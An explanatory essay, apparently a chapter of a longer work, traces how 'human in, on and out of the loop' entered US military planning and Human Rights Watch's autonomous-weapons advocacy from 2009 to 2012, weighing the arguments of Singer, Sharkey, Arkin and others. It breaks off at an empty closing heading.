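# How human-in-, on- and out-of-the-loop categories entered weapons policy and advocacy, 2009–2012

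## What the loop is, and which documents carried the phrase

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe the part a person plays when a weapon attacks. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it does both by itself while a person watches and can override it, and a human out of the loop if it does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, defined the three classes this way in *Losing Humanity*, its November 2012 report against what it calls fully autonomous weapons.

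American military planners had already been writing about people in and on the loop, often in reference to flying aircraft. Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive is fifteen pages long and does not contain the word "loop". Readers have matched the two vocabularies to each other ever since. How well they match depends on which process the loop describes and what kind of document each phrase comes from.

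### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target takes several steps, and a machine can do some of them while a person does the rest. The usual American list is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, which appears as "F2T2EA" among the abbreviations in the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). Soldiers also call it the "kill chain", and The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference, uses both names.

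Suppose an aircraft is searching for a truck that carries a rocket launcher. A sensor detects something on a road (find). The crew or its software identifies the object and its exact location (fix), then keeps it in view as it moves (track). Somebody decides to attack the truck and chooses a weapon (target). An operator or a computer fires, and the missile's guidance steers it to the truck (engage). The damage is then checked, and a second strike may follow (assess).

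Other lists divide the sequence differently. *Find* and *fix* are roughly what a civilian would call detecting and identifying, while *target* covers both selecting the target and deciding to fire. A US Army manual, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for The Targeting Process*, has four functions: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Deciding comes first because the commander and staff settle which targets to look for before anyone has seen one. So a person may have made a real choice about an attack hours before the weapon fires, even if nobody is watching when it does. Any scheme based only on the last moment would miss that choice.

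Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on two acts, selecting a target and engaging it, and "select" is the more ambiguous term. In ordinary English, software that picks forty vehicles out of a video feed has selected them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, defines the word more narrowly, so that a target is selected only once someone or something has decided that it, or the group it belongs to, "is to be engaged".

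The narrow meaning still lets the machine do a great deal. The directive's glossary allows a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target. As long as a human decides which targets to engage, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, the lowest class the directive covers. The definition doesn't settle how much an operator really decides when software has found the candidates and pointed them out.

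### What "the loop" can mean

Engineers used the phrase "man in the loop" well before 2009. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction, and a pilot who reads an instrument and moves the stick is part of one. By 1998 the Pentagon's glossary of simulation terms had an entry for human-in-the-loop models, which require human interaction, and airmen used the phrase for bombs that a crew member steered by a television picture until impact.

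In *Losing Humanity*, the loop is the decision to fire. The question is whether a weapon needs a human command before each attack, regardless of who, if anyone, is steering the aircraft.

People who build and fly unmanned aircraft are often concerned mainly with steering. An operator can fly by hand or set a route for the autopilot to follow. The Wasp III, a hand-launched camera aircraft, allowed both, and by 2009 the US Air Force counted 442 of them in its purchased inventory. Nobody steers a Wasp on a programmed route, but it carries no weapon, so there is no shot to authorise. The Air Force's planners used "man on the loop" in their list of assumptions to explain supervisory control of unmanned aircraft, in which a person directs and monitors an automated system and can step in, instead of operating it by hand.

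Whether a human is in the loop can depend on whether the loop means steering the vehicle or firing its weapons, since one can be automated without the other. An armed drone may hold its course on autopilot while its crew commands every shot, which puts a human in the loop for firing but not for steering. The reverse is true of a warship with a sailor at the helm and a close-in gun that, once switched to automatic, shoots at an incoming missile without a further order.

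The Air Force planners meant yet another loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting known as the OODA loop. John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed the idea from air combat. A pilot sees what his opponent is doing, interprets it using his training and experience, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The situation has then changed, and he starts again. Boyd claimed that whoever completes the cycle faster leaves the other side responding to a situation that no longer exists. Headquarters and whole armies go through the cycle too, and many of the decisions made in it, such as where to move or when to jam a radar, do not involve firing a weapon.

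The planners expected unmanned aircraft to compress the cycle, and forecast that by 2047 technology would cut the time for one circuit to micro- or nanoseconds. At that pace the two middle steps nearly disappear, and the planners wrote of a "perceive and act" vector in place of a loop. A person cannot perform a step in a cycle that short, and can only set limits beforehand or watch and interrupt. The forecast was about reaction times in combat generally. The planners treated a machine's authority to make lethal decisions as a separate matter for political and military leaders to resolve. A reader thinking only of the firing decision can easily mistake the forecast for a plan to hand that decision to machines.

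### What weapons did around 2009

Unmanned aircraft were already well established by this time. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) reports that they flew almost 500,000 hours in 2009 in support of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan alone. They were originally used for reconnaissance, but the Predator and the larger Reaper also carried missiles. Their crews generally operated them from far away through a communications link.

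The US Department of Defense stated in the same document that, with the armed unmanned systems then in service, a human made both the decision to use force and the decision to engage a specific target. It added that for decades it had also operated defensive systems with "human-supervised autonomous modes" to protect crewed ships and installations. This is the department's account of its own conduct, in a passage about compliance with the law of war, and it covers only American weapons. Still, the department was keen to reassure readers and had little reason to mention the autonomous modes if it didn't have them.

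Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gives examples of such defences: the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships; C-RAM, which protects bases against rockets, artillery and mortars; and Israel's Iron Dome, which entered service only in 2011. Each senses an incoming munition and responds automatically to neutralise it, because a missile close to a ship leaves only seconds to react, and a crew that had to approve each shot would often do so too late.

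Weapons in use in 2009 included some in which a crew commanded each shot and others that could fire by themselves under supervision. There was no agreed example of the third class, weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though it drew most of the attention. Human Rights Watch itself wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist".

### The documents and their force

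A roadmap is both a forecast and a case for funding. Michael Donley, Secretary of the Air Force, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, signed the 2009 Flight Plan. The Flight Plan sets many firm-looking dates, including one for demonstrating automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper by September 2010. But the US Air Force committed to this work only "if funding and resources can be identified", and it assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time.

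The department-wide roadmaps are much the same. In its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap* for 2007 to 2032, the US Department of Defense called the document its plan for "future prioritization and funding". The 2011 edition, written partly for companies deciding where to put their research money, opens with imagined scenes from future operations and a warning that they are not requirements. *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap*, a Pentagon news story (Garamone, 2013), called the next edition a report to Congress. A roadmap that shows machines making more decisions in 2030 does not give officers permission to let them do so today.

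Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, an internal department order that binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Much of it sets out what designers and reviewers "shall" do. If a proposed weapon falls outside the uses the directive permits, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, they can ask the deputy secretary to waive the conditions for approval, except the legal review.

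Human Rights Watch pointed out several limits to the directive's reach. The directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes. It is also a department policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it, as it did in January 2023 with the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The US Department of Defense prefaced the 2012 definitions with a note that they are "for the purpose of this Directive", so anyone who applies them in another debate goes beyond what the department claimed for them.

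Human Rights Watch wrote the 50-page report *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. According to *Losing Humanity report*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that grew up around the issue, the report calls on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. It is not legally binding, but a commentator at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, thought a full report meant more than a press release because it showed that Human Rights Watch was committing thought and resources and perhaps preparing to lead a coalition like those against landmines and cluster munitions. The commentator also thought the report had a sharper target than earlier arguments, which had conflated fully autonomous weapons with drones. Human Rights Watch and the clinic needed categories that separated the weapons they wanted banned from the ones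 they did not, so those categories may be less useful for other purposes, such as approving a new missile.

In May 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, he raised many objections to autonomous weapons and called for national moratoria. A special rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Council appoints, and governments don't have to follow the rapporteur's recommendations.

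### Timeline

The report and the directive of November 2012 appeared too close together for either to be a reply to the other. Human Rights Watch compared their terms about five months later.

- **18 May 2009:** The US Air Force issues its Flight Plan for unmanned aircraft, with "man on the loop" as a term for supervisory control.
- **October 2011:** The US Department of Defense publishes its roadmap for fiscal years 2011 to 2036.
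- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch releases *Losing Humanity*, with the in, on and out categories.
- **21 November 2012:** The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, with classes of its own.
- **15 April 2013:** Human Rights Watch publishes its review of the directive and pairs each of its loop categories with one of the Pentagon's terms.

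## "On the loop" in US military plans for unmanned systems, 2009–2011

The 2009 Flight Plan is 82 pages long, but the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" appear in only a few lines, once in the list of assumptions and again on two consecutive pages about the path to autonomy. Most of the document concerns budgets, training, maintenance, radio frequencies and access to civilian airspace. In 2009 the Air Force was mostly concerned with how many aircraft one person could look after, but by the time Human Rights Watch quoted the plan in 2012, the organization was using "the loop" for the decision to fire.

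### Where the phrases appear

The sixth of the US Air Force's ten assumptions, on page 14, is that robust command and control makes supervisory control, which the planners also called "man on the loop", possible. Command and control here includes the communications through which a crew directs an aircraft. A person can supervise from a distance only while messages get through. The assumption is therefore as much about radios and satellites as about the aircraft's automation, and it does not mention weapons.

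On page 41 the planners forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". They did not say which decisions, so the phrase could cover anything from steering round a storm to launching a missile. Just before this they discussed how quickly a machine could complete the OODA loop. Just after it they forecast that artificial intelligence would let systems make combat decisions and act on them, within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input. That sentence begins with "Simultaneously", which suggests that they saw this as a second development alongside the move from "in" to "on".

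The planners then wrote that, before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to settle whether machines should have this ability at all, when to use it, who is responsible for mistakes and what limits to place on the machines. The planners singled out nuclear strike, where they thought the technology might be ready before the safeguards. They wanted leaders to discuss these questions soon, so that the answers could guide development.

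If the leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would decide how much to grant for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. People would monitor the operation and could override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". This is the closest the planners came to what Human Rights Watch later called a human on the loop, although they did not use the phrase in that paragraph. A person can only override a bad decision after noticing it, and the planners did not explain how a human monitor would keep up with machines as fast as the ones they forecast.

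One page later, the planners described their first step towards autonomy, multi-aircraft control, as automating basic mission profiles "with man in the loop". In multi-aircraft control, one pilot handles several aircraft at once. But a pilot who watches over several aircraft on automatic is also exercising supervisory control, which the planners had called "man on the loop" on page 14. They defined neither phrase and do not seem to have chosen carefully between "in" and "on".

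The phrase "out of the loop" does not appear in these passages or in the later pages on full autonomy. The planners wrote of future aircraft that would act "with limited or little human input", which could describe an out-of-the-loop weapon or a reconnaissance aircraft that navigates back to base by itself.

### Crews, speed and data links

The US Air Force needed far more people to operate unmanned aircraft than it had. The number of Predator patrols, each of which kept an aircraft over its area around the clock, had risen by more than 520 percent since the start of the war on terror. The goal was 50 Predator and Reaper patrols by fiscal year 2011. The Air Force calculated that all its unmanned aircraft would need nearly 15,000 airmen, including about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators to work the cameras, 5,500 maintainers, and 5,300 people to process and analyse what the aircraft collected.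 It was already about 100 pilots short for its medium and large unmanned aircraft.

Much of this effort went into surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) gives an example from Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Predators spent 6,000 hours finding and tracking Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, before two F-16 fighters took six minutes to bomb him.

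In 2009 one operator could control only one aircraft, which might spend several hours a day flying between its base and its mission area. The planners wanted new software and displays that would let one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four aircraft in "benign operations". Four aircraft with one pilot and one sensor operator each need eight people. The new arrangement would need five, a saving of 37.5 percent. This is close to the planners' own estimate that transit flights would need up to 40 percent fewer operators, though they did not show how they reached that figure. The saving is entirely in pilots, since each aircraft would still have its own sensor operator. Nobody would give up a decision to fire, because there are no targets to fire at in transit.

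Besides automatic take-off, landing and transit, the planners described swarms, in which a single operator would monitor a group of partly autonomous aircraft. The aircraft would fly themselves to an area, avoid hitting each other and detect possible targets with image-processing software, and the network would assign the best aircraft to each request for pictures. A "loyal wingman" would accompany a crewed aircraft and could carry extra weapons for it. Some of the proposed supervision was unrelated to combat. For example, people would monitor large cargo aircraft as they taxied, refuelled and loaded pallets by themselves.

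The planners wanted a later medium-sized aircraft to fly lethal and non-lethal missions in a swarm "at the command of a single pilot". That might mean that the pilot approves each shot, or only that the pilot sends the swarm on its mission. Human Rights Watch's categories depend on this difference, but the passage was about saving manpower, so the planners had little reason to specify which they meant.

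The planners also wanted faster decisions, which they thought were critical for countering adversaries seeking automated aircraft of their own. They referred readers to a classified Air Force annex for those threats, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this argument was.

The third motive was that the connection between crew and aircraft was unreliable. Most of the Air Force's unmanned aircraft flew beyond their crews' line of sight and were linked to them almost exclusively by commercial satellites, where the military competed with television and telephone companies for capacity. The planners put the annual cost of commercial capacity for 50 patrols at about $25 million. An enemy could also exploit the unencrypted links used by the Predator and Reaper, or jam the satellite signals that an aircraft used to determine its position. The planners conceded that even after improvements there would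 never be "a 100 percent guarantee" that a message would reach the other end.

Unreliable communication links are a good reason to build aircraft that can carry on without instructions, but they also make human supervision harder. The person on the loop needs the link to see what the aircraft is doing and to override it. If the link fails during an autonomous attack, that person is out of the loop, even though nobody decided to remove them. The planners did not discuss this case, but they did propose keeping a mix of crewed and unmanned aircraft in case the links failed or leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

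### What "full autonomy" meant

The last stage of the plan, for fiscal years 2025 to 2047, is headed "Path Toward Full Autonomy". The US Air Force distinguished full autonomy from the automation it wanted first. An automated aircraft might change course by itself to avoid traffic or bad weather, but it would still follow decision rules that people had programmed. A fully autonomous one would use artificial intelligence to make and carry out complex decisions. The technologies the Air Force listed for this stage included automatic target engagement, swarming, automated maintenance, automated refuelling in the air and hypersonic flight. It expected "a revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare".

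The planners were fairly realistic about the technical difficulty of autonomous targeting. Target-recognition software in 2009 usually compared sensor data with stored templates of the intended target, which becomes harder and slower with more kinds of target and more varied surroundings. Many of the algorithms were also designed to recognise military equipment, and the planners expected enemies to find ways round them. They concluded that an autonomous targeting system would need to be able to learn.

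The whole stage again depends on legal and policy decisions that would permit it. Even the Air Force's "full autonomy" leaves a person with some control, because humans would still be able to change the level of autonomy for different types or phases of a mission. In Human Rights Watch's scheme, an aircraft that selected and attacked targets would probably count as on the loop if the person could really step in during an attack. It would count as out of the loop if the person could only choose a setting before take-off, and the planners' wording allows for both arrangements.

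They were more specific about the workforce. Fewer operators would fly individual sorties, and relatively few "mission directors" would direct swarms. Spending on personnel would shift from operations and maintenance to design and development, because programmers could put new tactics into the aircraft at any time, or the aircraft could learn them from others in the swarm. Some of the judgement about how to fight would move from the crew to the people who write the software, who would not be among those watching the aircraft in flight.

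### Other American plans, and a British one

The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* is dated 20 April 2009, about a month before the Air Force's Flight Plan, which lists it as a reference. It covers land, sea and air systems, and much of it is a catalogue, with entries for 34 unmanned aircraft systems and 22 kinds of ground vehicle or robot, several of which clear mines or dispose of bombs. It also lists technologies under development, from artificial muscles to software that lets several vehicles search a road network together. Autonomy in most of these machines means moving about or finding things, and has little to do with choosing whom to attack.

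In the next edition, of October 2011, the US Department of Defense gave the same three reasons for more autonomy as the Air Force had: to reduce the manpower burden, to depend less on full-time high-speed communications links and to cut "decision loop cycle time". The loop here is again the OODA loop. The department also wanted developers to consider cost, policy and public opinion, among other things.

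The 2011 edition describes four levels of autonomy. At the first, a human operator makes all the decisions. At the second, the operator can hand over functions such as engine control, and at the third, the machine can start actions by itself within the tasks that a person has given it. At the fourth, the machine receives goals and works out the tasks without further human interaction, though a person can still enter the loop in an emergency or change the goals. The scale resembles a finer version of in, on and out of the loop, but it applies to everything an unmanned system does, not only its use of weapons. An unarmed submarine that surveys the seabed by itself might be at the fourth level.

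The department dealt with lethal force separately, on page 17. It said that for the foreseeable future humans would keep control over decisions to use force and over which individual targets to attack with lethal force. This was firmer than the Air Force's position two years earlier, which left the matter for leaders to resolve. However, the department did not say how long the "foreseeable future" would last, though its roadmap looked ahead to 2036.

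Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, was more concerned with whether anyone could trust autonomous systems to work. In *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study of research priorities for the following two decades, he expected machines to improve so much that humans would become the weakest component in many systems. But he thought engineers could already build systems with more autonomy than they could certify, because they lacked good enough methods for verifying the software. This obstacle would remain even if political leaders answered every ethical question in favour of autonomy. The Flight Plan had likewise expected people to develop trust in these systems step by step.

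The Army-led office responsible for ground robots published its own roadmap in July 2011. Its immediate goal was "supervised autonomy" and its ultimate goal was full autonomy. An operator driving a robot remotely must pay constant attention to get it round a ditch or through a doorway. With supervised autonomy, the operator can give the robot a task and look away from the screen, which is much the same benefit as for aircraft.

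British planners used "autonomous" more strictly. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of March 2011, reserved the word for systems that can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action from it. Under this definition, a system that follows programmed rules with predictable results is only automated, even if no one supervises it. A promise not to build autonomous weapons would therefore rule out much less than an American reader might suppose. The ministry also wrote that it had no current intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain, which is a more useful commitment because it covers automated systems too.

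### How people read the Flight Plan in 2009

The Air Force presented the plan as a way to meet demand. In *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*, a US Air Force news release of 15 July 2009, General Schwartz singled out multi-aircraft control as something the programme should move towards. The release says the plan offers unmanned alternatives for some crewed missions without requiring the Air Force to replace them. It does not mention lethal decisions by machines.

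At a Pentagon press conference on 23 July, senior officers stressed the extent of continuing human involvement. General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, said that unmanned systems were unmanned in name only and that airmen took part in "every step of the process". According to Gilmore's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, Deptula compared the state of unmanned aircraft with that of crewed aircraft in the 1920s and said that replacing conventional fighters and their pilots was a long way off. Colonel Eric Mathewson, who directed the Air Force's task force on unmanned aircraft, said the plan contained "concepts and possibilities" that would change over time. Gilmore was writing for the military's own press service, so the article presents the plan much as the Air Force wanted the public to see it.

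The technology press focused on page 41 of the plan. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* describes a drone that could fly over a target and decide whether to attack without human intervention. The article mentions that people would monitor the drones and could override them, but it omits the condition that leaders must first settle the legal and ethical questions. It also claims that the Air Force planned to have such drones operational by 2047, whereas the plan described what machines would be able to do by then, assuming leaders allowed it. Engadget also complained, fairly, that the plan was extremely vague about how any of this would come about.

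Michael Isherwood, a retired Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, wrote the December article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He too expected unmanned wingmen to use weapons as one of their "autonomous tasks", which he mentioned alongside automated landings and avoiding bad weather. His list of challenges covers crews and training, civilian airspace, insecure communications and a flying culture that did not regard unmanned aircraft as equals, but not the authority to kill. He described one pilot controlling several aircraft but did not use the phrase "on the loop".

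The technology site Engadget and a fighter pilot both came away from the plan expecting aircraft that attack by themselves. The plan put supervision, automation and autonomous attack on the same "path", so a reader could reasonably take autonomous attack as the goal.

### What the Air Force kept

The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced the Flight Plan on 17 February 2014. RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft", a name that reminds readers of the pilot. The document looks ahead to 2038 instead of 2047 and was meant to balance the Flight Plan's vision with "the reality of constrained resources". In the chapter on enabling concepts, the section on autonomy covers only improvements to multi-aircraft control, with entries on transit flights and on several aircraft cooperating automatically. It has no counterpart to the Flight Plan's heading about a path toward full autonomy.

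The Air Force continued to use "the loop" to refer to flying. When it released a separate plan for small unmanned aircraft in 2016, Colonel Brandon Baker, its director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, argued for taking the man "out of the loop" and putting him "on the loop". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he meant a pilot who now controlled one aircraft should be in charge of a fleet of small ones that could largely operate by themselves. A human would still make the decisions about airstrikes. Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, these aircraft would have a human in the loop if every attack required a human command.

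## Scholars and campaigners on humans leaving the loop, 2009–2012

The Air Force planners expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and left political and military leaders to decide whether machines should ever attack by themselves. From 2009, some academics and campaigners argued that these leaders were already losing control of that decision. Several of them wanted governments to ban armed autonomous machines before anyone could deploy them.

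They argued, roughly, that the speed of combat, the number of machines each person has to look after and the danger of jamming all push people out of the decision to fire. Because each step away from human control is small and seems reasonable at the time, they saw no obvious place to stop and concluded that governments must set a limit in advance. This argument combines several people's work, and some of those who supplied the evidence for it did not want a ban.

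### The human role in weapons already in service

In his essay *In the Loop?*, Peter W. Singer (2009) objected that officers and defence experts either changed the subject when armed robots came up or promised that a human would always be in the loop. Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, published the essay in January 2009, about four months before the Flight Plan, and drew on several years of interviews for his book *Wired for War*. He argued that people had begun to leave the loop long before there were robots to replace them. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight calculated when a B-17 should drop its bombs. By the first Gulf War, a B-52's navigation computer opened the bomb bay doors and released the weapons.

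His main example was Aegis, a computer system that has defended US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles since the 1980s. It has four modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew works with the system to judge what to shoot and when. In automatic special mode, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In automatic mode, the operators receive data, but the system works without them. In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override it in every mode.

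On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Singer, the ship's Aegis system had displayed the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14 fighter. The aircraft's own signals showed that it was civilian, he wrote, but none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew was willing to challenge the computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets and shot them down. The battery crews had only seconds to decide. Singer concluded that the humans in the loop had in practice held only a veto, which they had been unwilling to use.

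The Vincennes case does not fit this conclusion well. Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, which gives the machine the least autonomy, and the crew authorised the shot, so there was a human in the loop under Human Rights Watch's later definition. The crew trusted the display over other evidence, which can happen however much formal authority people have. A rule requiring a human command before each shot would have changed nothing. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had too little time.

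Singer quoted Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel, who thought the person in the loop was already becoming a supervisor, serving as a fail-safe if the system malfunctions. This was almost exactly the role that Air Force planners soon called "man on the loop", but Singer had no separate name for it and treated it as a weakened form of being in the loop. *Robots at War* (2009), a post on the robot ethics blog Moral Machines, picked out the same passage from a magazine excerpt of Singer's book and presented it as confirmation that talk of keeping humans in the loop did not reflect the growing autonomy of armed robots.

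Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009) described two changes that are easy to confuse. According to the publisher's summary, people will first leave the battlefield and may one day also be largely excluded from the "decision cycle". The crew of a remotely piloted drone is off the battlefield but still decides whether to fire. "Decision cycle" could mean either that decision or the whole of Boyd's OODA loop.

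Philip Alston (2010), in *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, gave the UN General Assembly a more reassuring account of current weapons. He wrote that a person chose the target and fired when lethal robots were used, and that armed forces had not yet used anything beyond semi-automated weapons against a target. Yet Singer had reported that C-RAM was already shooting down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command. The accounts probably differ because Alston was mostly concerned with armed vehicles and sentry guns that might kill people, while C-RAM fires at munitions.

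Alston also listed the Israeli Harpy among the drones with a "man in the loop". This was probably a mistake, because the Harpy is generally known to search for enemy radars and dive onto them without further orders. The labels were not easy to apply, even for someone who had read much of the technical literature.

### Speed, numbers and jamming

A missile or mortar round can arrive before anyone has time to approve a shot at it. Singer thought this argument for automatic fire would extend from munitions to gunmen. Robot makers had added "counter-sniper" devices that automatically find anyone who shoots and point a laser at them, and a US officer he quoted observed that a machine that can do this with a laser can also do it with a bullet.

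Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia, argued in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that automation could spread through air combat. They reasoned that once unmanned fighters manoeuvre too fast for people to control in detail, their weapons might have to work at the same speed. Fighters also attack targets on the ground, so the automation could reach those attacks as well.

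Speed is a much weaker reason to automate most of the attacks drones were making. A crew that has watched a house for a week can usually take another minute. Anderson and Waxman's point about ground attack plausibly describes how designers extend a technology, but it does not show that ground attacks need such speed.

An armed force saves on crews only if one person can look after several machines. The US Army planned to have two soldiers supervise ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. But Singer reported that operators' performance fell by an average of 50 percent when they controlled two unmanned aircraft instead of one. Noel Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, likewise held that one soldier cannot remotely operate several robots. Alston repeated the 50 percent figure and thought that lethal errors would become more likely as each person supervised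 more machines. A person in charge of more machines than they could follow would be supervising them in name only.

These findings lead to more autonomy only if armed forces insist on having fewer operators. An operator who struggles with two aircraft could go back to one. The Air Force's shortage of crews made that unlikely, but leaders could have made different choices about money and staff. The 50 percent figure comes from people controlling aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a supervisor would miss a wrongful attack.

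An enemy can disarm a robot that needs permission to fire by jamming its link to the operator. Singer wrote that officers who disliked taking humans out of the loop still wanted an exception for when the link was jammed. Anderson and Waxman expected that engineers might cut the link themselves and leave the machine to its own programming. Their example was the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy drone that reportedly received commands in short bursts, each triggering a preset routine.

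The Sentinel's routines were for surveillance, though. A drone that loses contact can circle, fly home or hold its fire, and Human Rights Watch itself cited returning to base after a malfunction as an example of a low level of autonomy. Jamming is a strong reason to automate flying, but it is a reason to automate firing only for a commander who would prefer an unsupervised attack to an abandoned mission.

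Some insiders doubted that the pressures would take humans out of the loop. Werner Dahm, whose study for the Air Force had stressed how hard it was to certify autonomous software, published "Killer Drones Are Science Fiction" in the Wall Street Journal in February 2012. Anderson and Waxman cited it as a dissenting view. They conceded that they knew of no plans to take the human out of the "weapon firing loop" of current drones, and that the military apparently saw no reason to do so, but their prediction was about later generations of weapons.

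### Small steps and stopping points

Singer thought that each exception to the rule of keeping humans in the loop made the next one easier. A robot might first be allowed to fire by itself when its link is cut, and later when someone shoots at it. The journalist Noah Shachtman told him that people tend to mind a robot that returns fire less than one that attacks first, because it is a "counterpunch". Once robots had a record of hitting the right targets, commanders would trust them with more. Singer called this a slippery slope and expected autonomous armed robots to arrive because they "make too much sense to the people that matter".

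Anderson and Waxman described a similar progression with a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers. At first the robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a human operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. Then the enemy learns to jam or hack the operator's connection to the robot, so the designers make the robot work without it. These stages match a human in, on and out of the loop, though Anderson and Waxman did not use those labels for them.

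A slippery slope is a prediction about what people will do, and it can fail if someone decides to stop. In this example, somebody has to approve the change from a command to a veto, redesign the robot and retrain the operators. The change looks gradual to someone who follows the technology over twenty years, but the officials who approve each new version can see quite well what they are giving up. The better version of Singer's worry is that each official will have a good local reason to approve, and nobody will be responsible for the overall direction.

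There were also proposals to limit what armed machines could attack. Singer mentioned a 2006 study by a Pentagon safety group that considered letting them destroy hostile weapons but not suspected combatants. He was unimpressed, because a robot could then shoot at a tank or a jeep, "just not the people in them". A limit based on the type of target might work for systems like C-RAM, which shoot at rockets with nobody inside, but fail for a robot that attacks vehicles.

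### Whether machines could obey the laws of war

Sharkey thought a machine could not apply the laws of war as well as a soldier. If he was right, it mattered more that people were leaving the loop. In the 2009 article, he wrote that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants, which the rule of distinction requires, or ensure a proportionate response, in which the military advantage outweighs the civilian casualties.

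Sharkey was more specific three years later in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. He accepted that sensors might be able to tell that something was a human, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, and armed forces might eventually use them against particular individuals in limited circumstances. He doubted that the systems would work on moving targets or from the air, and noted that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Even perfect face recognition would only help with people whose faces were already on file, and would not show whether a stranger with a rifle was a fighter, a farmer or a policeman.

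Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believed that machines might do better than soldiers. In Alston's summary, Arkin argued that robots lack fear and other emotions and that engineers could program them to comply with humanitarian law and rules of engagement. A robot also does not need to put its own survival first, so it could hold its fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin and his colleagues were working on software, which they called an "ethical governor", to constrain a machine's use of lethal force.

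Alston also reported that Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro and others had replied that Arkin was making unproven assumptions about what rules are and how a machine could understand them. A soldier applying the rule of proportionality has to weigh things the rule does not list, and draws on values a program would not have. Alston did not know what test would establish that a robot could make such judgements, and he noted that few robots in the field had been through rigorous or standardised testing.

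Arkin's comparison with soldiers is fair, because soldiers do kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. But his claim was about machines that engineers might build, while Sharkey was describing the sensors and software that existed at the time. Better technology could therefore resolve much of Sharkey's objection, so a permanent ban needs a further reason that would still apply to a very capable machine.

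Campaigners found that reason in responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity. Alston listed the candidates: the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander, the manufacturer, and the soldier who could have stepped in but did not. He thought it was usually easy to work out who is responsible when a weapon is remotely controlled. He also asked how closely a person has to supervise a robot to be responsible for what it does. That question is hardest to answer for a human on the loop, who may be blamed for an attack they had no real chance to stop. Arkin thought systems could be designed to assign responsibility, and one of his papers proposed advising operators of their responsibility before a mission.

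Asaro also made the legal argument that Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and other treaties tacitly assume that human beings make the decisions about weapons and targets. Anderson, who describes the argument in the Opinio Juris blog post *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), found it thoughtful and creative but was not persuaded that it was the law as it stood. The people who drafted Protocol I had little reason to consider any other kind of decision-maker, so their silence is perhaps better treated as a reason to write a new rule than as evidence that one already exists.

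### Proposals for a line

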